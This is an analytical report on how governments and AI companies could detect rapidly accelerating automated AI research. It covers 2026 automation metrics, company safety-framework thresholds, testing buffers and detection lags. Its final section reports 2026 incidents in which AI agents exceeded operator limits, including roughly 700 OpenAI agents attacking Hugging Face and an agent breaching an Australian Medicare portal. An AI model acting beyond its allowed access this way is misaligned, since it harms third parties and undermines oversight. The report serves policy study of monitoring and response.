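The positions imply very different lead times, even with the same start and endpoint. The lead times in the table run from full automation until software progress reaches ten times today's pace. The figures in months come from the earlier calculations.

| What turns out to be true | Raw lead time |
|---|---|
| Replacing human researchers immediately makes progress ten times faster | None |
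| AI labour can replace experiments, and r is at or above the average estimate | About 8 to 37 months |
| The same strong feedback as in the 17-month calculation, but each round takes at least three months | About 27 months |
| Software alone is too weak, but revenue pays for enough new chips | Probably years |
| Experiments limit progress, or the loop fizzles | No endpoint, though a limited speed-up is possible |
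| People keep finding research work that AI cannot do | No starting point, though progress may be very fast |

If people keep finding work that AI cannot do, a warning threshold set at full automation would never trigger a response, however fast progress became. A threshold based on the measured pace of progress would at least register the acceleration. If there is an immediate tenfold jump, the full-automation threshold would trigger a response too late. Only an earlier milestone could leave any time to act, and the government would have to respond to it before knowing whether the feedback loop could sustain itself.

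## The 2026 automation figures from Anthropic and OpenAI: what early signals show

Anthropic and OpenAI have already passed some of the milestones that a government might choose as early warnings. In 2026, both companies published figures on how much of their own research AI was doing. Some of these figures are of little help in predicting whether rapid acceleration will follow, and the more informative ones came later.

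### The share of code that AI writes

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Before the February 2025 preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from automatic tools, not people.

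The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because line counts don't measure quality.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, modelled what the eightfold rise implies. If every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build, that work limits how much code engineers can produce, however fast the coding becomes. An engineer who spent half her time on the other work could at most double her output. An eightfold rise therefore means that the other work used to take an eighth of engineers' time or less, that AI has sped it up too, or that engineers now do less of it for each line of code.

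Anthropic's own examples suggest that the last explanation is at least partly right. Its staff use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as building exploratory tools and fixing old problems. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not advance AI research by four years.

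A high share of AI-written code is a weak sign of what comes next. The share also has little room left to rise, so it cannot reflect much further automation.

### An index of the work that Claude leads

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure called the R&D Automation Index. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the index rates research and development tasks on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

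Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the share at the beginning of the year as "effectively nothing". More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, where an AI system identifies a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution, all without human involvement.

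Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic compiled the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement without those records.

Two readings are also too few to establish a trend. If the share kept rising by about four percentage points a month, Claude would lead 90% of the work around the end of November 2027. If the share instead followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, it would reach 90% around the start of February 2027, ten months earlier, based on the same two readings (taking the first as 1%). In both cases, a person would still be supervising the work.

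The index also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Davidson's 2023 formulas give a rough range. If Claude did its 26% of the work with no human time, research would run between 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 and 1 ÷ 0.74³ = 2.5 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller because people still supervise, or larger because Claude also does much of the work at level 3.

### Tasks that need research judgement

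On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration*, the company defined this as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both wrote the definition and judged whether it had met it. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

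OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would be 18 months after the intern. That interval comes from a company plan, though, and the writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), read OpenAI's own chart of results on real research tasks as flat.

A small independent study also suggests that AI agents can complete tasks without doing good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

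Agents did much better in an Anthropic experiment where they could track their progress with a score. They worked on whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

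Anthropic also tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

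This test favours the models because Anthropic chose moments where the researcher could have done better. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Choosing what to try next is the part of research that people still mostly do, so a sharp rise in the 20% figure would be stronger evidence of approaching full automation than another rise in the share of code, though it would probably come later.

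### Measuring the pace of progress

The most direct evidence is the rate at which AI capabilities are improving. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. On 5 November, METR published an assessment which found that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

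The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Lifland and colleagues used METR's report to estimate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is less than a doubling.

METR also had newer data. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models the company had not yet released. Three of these had finished training between July and October, and people outside the company could not include them. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, noted that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. A government relying on public models would therefore have detected the speed-up months late, even with a good measure.

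Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress without starting a feedback loop. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change at Anthropic. It was less sure of its other conclusions, since the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

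Other estimates from the same company were much larger but much less reliable. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and lack of detail.

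Revenue is easier for outsiders to follow, but it can also mislead them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of the total increases, even if neither company's own growth rate rises.

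Even experts who accept METR's findings disagree about what they mean. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own formal threshold for dramatic acceleration. Days earlier, Anthropic had written in a stock market filing only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a separate company analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

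### How far a signal should change the estimate

An example with invented numbers shows what a government gives up by acting early. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance of rapid acceleration. An early signal, such as AI writing most of a company's code, would appear in 90% of futures with rapid acceleration and 60% of those without it. A late signal, such as a sustained, independently confirmed rise in the pace of progress, would appear in 80% of futures with rapid acceleration and 5% of those without it.

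Out of 1,000 possible futures, 300 contain an acceleration. The table shows how many of them produce each signal.

| | Early signal | Late signal |
|---|---|---|
| Appears, acceleration follows | 270 | 240 |
| Appears, no acceleration follows | 420 | 35 |
| Probability of acceleration once it appears | 270 ÷ 690 = 39% | 240 ÷ 275 = 87% |
| Accelerations with no signal | 30 | 60 |

The early signal raises the estimate by only nine percentage points, because it is common in both kinds of future. If AI were still writing little of the companies' code, the estimate would change more, falling from 30% to about 10%.

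The late signal is far more convincing, but it misses one acceleration in five, and those it detects may already be well under way. In the 17-month calculation, the pace reaches tenfold less than eight months after it doubles, so a government with a combined lag of 14 months would act about six months after the tenfold point.

Combining early signals helps only to the extent that they are independent. Three independent signals, each as informative as the one in the example, would raise the estimate from 30% to 59%. But the share of code that AI writes, the amount of code per engineer and the staff's own estimates of their productivity all rise when a company gets a better coding model. If that model explains all three, the second and third add nothing, and the estimate should stay at the 39% that one signal supports. Evidence about a different part of the process, such as whether AI can choose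 good experiments, would add more.

### What a false alarm would cost

A government that acted whenever the early signal appeared would be wrong in 61% of cases. The most obvious harm would be delaying the benefits of more advanced AI, which Fist and colleagues say include faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. A broad restriction could also slow the spread of existing systems that have nothing to do with automated research.

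Stopping research inside private companies requires strong powers, which a government might keep or use for something else. Fist and colleagues warn against creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a small set of companies. Emergency measures against an acceleration are especially hard to end because, if nothing happens, officials can claim the measures worked, and nobody can easily show that the alarm was false.

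Early action could also favour companies that disclose less. Anthropic published its automation index voluntarily. If a government restricted any company whose AI led a quarter of its research, Anthropic would be an obvious first target, while a rival that published nothing could carry on. Other companies would learn to withhold their figures, which would lengthen the detection lag. Anthropic argues that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

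Finally, a false alarm would give sceptics an example to point to, and officials would probably take longer to accept the next warning, even if the evidence for it were better. In September, President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax", according to Ghaffary.

Early action can still be worthwhile despite these costs, but they limit how drastic it should be. Suppose that halting the riskiest research costs 50 units and would prevent 100 units of harm if an acceleration was coming. At a probability of 39%, the halt prevents 39 units on average, less than it costs. At 87%, it prevents 87 units and is worthwhile. But if waiting for the late signal leaves time to prevent only half the harm, the average benefit falls to about 44 units, again below the cost. A reporting rule that costs 1 unit and would prevent 5 is worthwhile at 39%, and even at the original 30%.

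### Starting with cheap steps

One response to an early signal is to start only measures that are cheap or easy to reverse, and to leave the expensive ones until the evidence improves. The most detailed plan of this kind comes from Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, who propose 23 measures they describe as "low-regret". They wrote it after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for the capacity to "pace" automated AI research.

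Each measure has to meet five criteria. It should target only serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and have minor downsides or clear benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should also avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating powers likely to be misused. The criteria therefore address most of the harm a false alarm could cause.

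The measures fall into seven areas, each of which would affect lead time differently.

| Area | Number of measures | Likely effect on lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by companies | 2 | Shortens the detection lag |
| Government expertise and intelligence | 3 | Shortens both lags |
| Guidelines for managing rapid progress | 1 | Shortens the response lag |
| Technology to verify what others are doing | 6 | Makes international limits quicker to agree |
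| Defences against cyber and biological attacks | 2 | Reduces harm even if nobody reacts in time |
| Extending the US lead in AI | 7 | Could give the US room to slow down, or speed up AI research |
| International cooperation | 2 | Shortens the response lag for joint action |

Some of the steps are inexpensive by government standards. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI for the US government, at least $84 million a year. They would also let it place staff inside the companies, where officials could see unreleased models months before the public does.

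Disclosure and prepared plans can help a government act much sooner without slowing the research itself. When lead time is counted from the superhuman coder in the AI 2027 forecast, the hypothetical government acts a month after superintelligence arrives. If disclosure cut its detection lag from five months to two and prepared plans cut its response lag from nine to five, it would act six months before superintelligence arrived. If the raw lead time were only three months, however, the same improvements would leave it four months late.

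Several of the measures are harder to describe as low-regret. Fist and colleagues want the US to build more power capacity and data centres, partly because a larger lead over China would give it more time to manage the risks. But whether compute bottlenecks would slow an acceleration is still unresolved. If they would, building more data centres would weaken that limit, and nobody could quickly reverse the investment.

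Fist and colleagues want companies to publish much more about their capabilities and how far they have automated research, but a weakness of the proposal is that they don't recommend a law requiring it. They would legally require public disclosure mainly of how companies manage risk, though they argue that the commercial and geopolitical concerns about publishing the rest are manageable.

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. If he is right, companies have the most reason to withhold the most diagnostic evidence, and publishing it could make the acceleration happen sooner. Giving government staff confidential access could avoid that problem, although the public would have to trust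 their judgement.

For the stage after preparation, Fist and colleagues propose moving resources instead of stopping research. Once a company crossed an agreed threshold, it would have incentives to shift computing power and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Raj reports that Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research computing power to safety in one week in July 2026, which leaves plenty of room for such a shift. A company could also reverse the shift if the alarm proved false, so it is a plausible response to evidence between the early and late signals.

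However, crossing the threshold would trigger only "consideration" of this shift, and the plan does not commit the government or the companies to carrying it out. Officials would still have to agree on what to do after the threshold was crossed, so much of the delay in responding would remain. Fist and colleagues defend the looser approach by arguing that the guidelines are mainly useful for planning for rapid progress, and that automation does not yet justify putting them into effect.

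The cheapest steps can begin without an early signal. Under the institute's criteria, they should be worthwhile even if dangerous automation never arrives, so waiting for AI to lead a certain share of research would only delay them. Many also take a long time. Anthropic points out that earlier systems for verifying arms agreements took decades to build, and a government that started building such a system after the late signal would be relying on technology it did not yet have.

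## Company safety frameworks: thresholds that warn early and thresholds that confirm late

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and sets out what the company will do when its models reach them. All three policies cover the automation of AI research, but they leave very different amounts of lead time. OpenAI can meet its strictest threshold by confirming a fivefold acceleration over several months, while Anthropic can meet its own based on a forecast. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold.

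### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it is capable of "recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research.

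Either of two findings is enough to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is met when a "generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace holds "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

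OpenAI intends its High threshold as a warning that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By that point, it wants to have made significant progress on the safety work that Critical will require. But the only safeguard it prescribes at High is tighter security. At Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, argues that the High threshold is not set too high, because models below it aren't frightening in this respect. The larger problem is the distance from High to Critical. METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled, although AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. A company in that position would meet neither definition of Critical. OpenAI's rules would require it to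 tighten security, but would require further safeguards only if it forecast that a model would reach Critical.

A lot of progress happens while a company waits for the lagging indicator. Three months at five times the 2024 pace is 15 research months, or about three generations of models. If "several months" meant six, the total would be 30 research months. The total is also higher if progress keeps accelerating during the wait. In the 17-month calculation, three months that begin at a fivefold pace contain almost 30 research months, though the equation is least reliable at that stage.

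The same calculation gives a rough lead time between each kind of threshold and the point where software improves ten times as fast as it does today. The thresholds in the two middle rows come before Anthropic's test, which requires the pace to double.

| Threshold | Months since full automation | Months left until tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman research agent (OpenAI, leading) | 0 | 17.1 |
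| Pace doubles | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| The past 12 months contain two years of progress | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Fivefold pace begins | 15.2 | 1.9 |
| Fivefold pace has lasted three months (OpenAI, lagging) | 18.2 | −1.1 |

The hypothetical government, whose lags total 14 months, would have time to spare only in the first row. The figures are approximate because OpenAI measures from 2024, which makes its threshold easier to reach than a fivefold increase on today's pace. Both companies also count gains from more computing power, so software alone would have to speed up by more than the stated factor.

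The leading indicator is early only relative to the lagging one. A superhuman research agent would arrive at about the time of full automation, which the AI 2027 forecast places almost two months after software progress passes the tenfold pace.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, argues that the lagging indicator also can't be measured. OpenAI gives no working definition of a generational improvement, no way to compare one release with another, and no number for "several months". The post proposes halting development when AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as judged by an independent body using METR's measure. That would be easier to check, but someone would first have to build and validate a set of tasks that long.

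OpenAI has acted before full confirmation in another category, cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It stepped up monitoring and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security requirements, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the classification in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, 25 days after the first warning. Applying the same standard to self-improvement would mean responding when OpenAI could no longer rule out a superhuman research agent, instead of waiting until it had one.

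OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level while the 2025 version was still in force. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It appears not to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2025 definitions still apply.

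### Anthropic's test of doubled progress

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two levels for AI research. The lower one described a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher one described a dramatic acceleration, with about two years of progress in one year. A company can test for the first by giving a single model a junior researcher's work, but it can judge the second only by comparing progress across many models.

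Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, when it also dropped an earlier commitment to pause. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company's threshold for automated research is now met if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace at which its models improve doubles.

For the doubling to count, the pace of progress must be twice both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. AI, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues. Engineers' reports of higher productivity don't satisfy the test.

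The wording "observe or expect" lets Anthropic treat the threshold as met before it has observed the doubling. This matters because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them. In the 17-month calculation, a company that waited for a full year of doubled progress would already be moving at four times the old pace when the year ended.

Anthropic's statements during 2026 show how it applied the test.

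| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, covering events to 15 July | AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of 2 |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| 26 October | Filing for its share sale | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amended filing | It had missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
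| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended filing | The threshold was met, based on expected future models |

The September figure comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Zinner quotes the filings. The last two entries are compatible because a system card, the safety document released with a model, assesses only that model, while the filing concerns the company's overall rate of progress. But an official who read only the system card would have gotten the wrong impression.

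The August report left a similar gap. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read both versions and calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. If the models had crossed it, the detection lag was almost four months, from 15 July to 10 November. At twice the old pace, research in that time would make as much progress as nearly eight months at the old pace.

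Nobody can measure progress precisely enough to distinguish a 1.97-fold acceleration from a doubling. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. A company that wanted to delay its response could cite the low figures for months without lying. A rule that started the response when a doubling became plausible would make this harder, but it would also cause more false alarms.

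Anthropic's use of forecasts also shortens the wait, but outsiders have little way to check them. METR said Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing some material, including forecasts for future models. The November filing doesn't identify the expected models or give the size or date of the acceleration. In May, METR had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

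Crossing the threshold does not stop Anthropic's research. Its planned response includes recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and testing models more thoroughly for hidden dangers. After the November determination, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. An earlier amended filing had raised the possibility of changing the policy to preserve human control over model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

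### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework names two critical capability levels for AI research. AI reaches the acceleration level when it has substantially accelerated AI progress relative to historical rates, and the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. The acceleration level resembles Anthropic's test but doesn't give a number for how much progress must accelerate.

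The company also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels. Passing one in testing prompts a closer assessment of the model, ideally while the critical level is still some way off. The *safety buffer* is the amount of progress between the alert threshold and the critical level.

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026, lists both levels as not reached. In October, the forecasting company FutureSearch judged that Google DeepMind was well short of even the alert thresholds, and gave it a 31% chance of reporting a crossing before the end of 2027. The entry "not reached" is of limited use as a warning because it would be the same three years before a crossing as three weeks before. An official would also need to know how close the model came to the alert threshold and how fast scores were rising.

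### How faster progress uses up a safety buffer

A buffer has to cover the progress that happens between tests as well as the time needed to respond. Suppose a company sets its alert six research months below the critical level and tests its models every three months. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alert at one test and carries on improving until the next. The time left when the alert finally comes is:

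time left = buffer ÷ pace − testing interval

| Pace (multiple of the reference pace) | Progress between tests | Time left at the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 research months | 3 months |
| 1.5 | 4.5 research months | 1 month |
| 2 | 6 research months | None |
| 5 | 15 research months | Critical level passed 1.8 months earlier |

A testing schedule that gave three months' warning at the old pace gives none once progress doubles. Testing more often solves only part of the problem. If the company needed three months to put its safeguards in place, then at a fivefold pace it would need a buffer of 15 research months even with continuous testing, and 30 with tests every three months.

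One remedy is to schedule tests by progress instead of by date. In its original 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models every time effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sixfold increase takes about nine months. At five times that pace, it takes less than two, so the tests would automatically become more frequent. But people need time to run them and interpret the results. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, so at the fivefold pace the next test would be due before a review that long had finished.

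OpenAI's 2025 framework ties tests to deployments, covering every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and major new agents that only its staff use. The interval between tests therefore depends on how often OpenAI deploys something new, though it can also choose to test a model during development if it foresees a severe risk. Since companies use new models internally before releasing them, tests before internal use matter most for this threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

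A model can also become more capable after it has passed a test, because people find better tools and instructions for it, so OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound. The buffer has to be large enough to cover those gains too.

Anthropic's last two risk reports came out in February and August. If progress were twice as fast as before, those six months would contain what used to be a year of progress. The August report covered events only to 15 July, so it was a month out of date when it appeared. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote, "A year ago that would have seemed fine."

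By contrast, a fixed delay in using new models slows research more as progress speeds up. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he recommended 60 to 90 days.

If a new generation takes three months to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 15%. If it takes four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, the same wait lengthens the cycle by half and reduces a fivefold pace to about 3.3 times. A 60-day wait would reduce it to about 1.6 times, and a 90-day wait to about 1.2 times. Researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller, but a waiting period preserves some lead time even if nobody has detected the acceleration.

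### Who finds out when a company crosses a threshold

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Executives can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Employees may ask for a summary. OpenAI publishes its findings for major deployments but may redact them, and it brings in outside testers when it decides a model warrants it.

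These disclosure rules do not cover notifying a government that a model has reached Critical in self-improvement. OpenAI does plan to consult US officials if it finds that a model has dangerous nuclear or radiological capabilities. Google DeepMind goes somewhat further in its 2025 framework. It aims to share information with government authorities when a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. But Google DeepMind itself decides whether its safeguards have dealt with the risk.

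Anthropic disclosed its November determination to investors in an amended prospectus. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. If Anthropic had not been preparing to sell shares, officials might have had to wait for the analysis it had promised to publish.

Some reporting duties now come from legislation instead. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California and European Union requirements.

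OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide thresholds. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports. OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, and it has begun publishing its own progress on perplexity. A developer can calculate perplexity during training, before the model has done any research. But perplexity doesn't measure how much a model speeds up research, so someone would first have to work out which score tends to come before an acceleration.

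## The 2026 AI agent incidents: how long governments took to find out

No government has yet had to detect a rapid acceleration inside an AI company, so evidence on the detection lag has to come from other events. The best-dated are incidents from 2026 in which AI agents acted outside the limits their operators had set. These were security incidents, so they are only a proxy for an acceleration, but information about them also had to get from a company's internal records to officials, who then had to believe it. This took 95 days in the incident with the fullest record.

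### Dates of the main incidents

| Incident (2026) | Company noticed | Government heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations, from April | Not given | Not given | 30 July |
| Test of Google's Gemini, May | Not given | Not given | Confirmed in September |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki, by June | Not given | Not given | September |
| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
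| Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Not given | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role), 26 August (full reports) |
| UK AI Security Institute's test runs, 25 to 28 July | No company involved | At once, as the tester | About a week later |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, knew about the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its data. An internal OpenAI alert followed on 19 July. According to Willison's blog post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

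Nine days passed between 11 July and that discovery, but OpenAI staff traced the origins of the breach to 7 May, 74 days before the company recognised it, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes signals well before the attack, and OpenAI conceded that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

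The first accounts also understated the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face. People had believed it was one or two, but METR's outside review put it at about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The review appeared on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had identified the agents as its own, so an official who accepted in July that OpenAI was responsible would still have been badly wrong about how many agents were involved.

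Other incidents took months to become public. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July covered breaches of three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Volunteer moderators on the German wiki were already deleting the agents' pages in June, according to Fortune (2026), but the wider public heard about them only in September, from outside researchers and the press. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI discussed the case publicly only after a Reuters story. The longest known delay is about 11 months. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists that incident, from October 2025, among OpenAI's disclosures of 16 September 2026.

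The shortest delay came when a government body ran the tests itself. The UK AI Security Institute published an incident report, which Chan and colleagues cite, about a week after its runs ended. It already had the records, so it did not have to wait for a company to share them. The comparison is slightly biased in the institute's favor, since its runs began days after the Hugging Face case had alerted everyone.

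### The four parts of a detection lag

A detection lag has four parts: the time it takes for the event to show in data, for the company to notice it, for outsiders to hear of it, and for them to believe it. The Medicare case can be divided this way because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from them. The next table uses Australian dates, which put the event on 19 June.

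| Part of the lag | Completed | Days |
|---|---|---|
| The event shows in data | 19 June | 0 |
| The company notices | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| Outsiders hear of it | 10 September | 29 |
| Outsiders believe it | 22 September | 12 |

OpenAI emailed the Australian government 83 days after the event, or 84 counting from the US date of the event to the Australian date of the email.

More than half of the 95 days passed before OpenAI's security team found the incident in a review of billions of past agent runs. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company began that review after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the record of the Medicare breach might have gone unread for much longer.

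OpenAI then waited another 29 days. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that reporting such cases was up to them, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

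The Australian government accounted for the last 12 days of the delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, and the agency responsible opened the email almost 36 hours later. Its staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and rated the impact as low. The minister's advisers heard on 17 September and the prime minister's office on 19 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute also heard on 19 September, after someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved it. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on 22 September.

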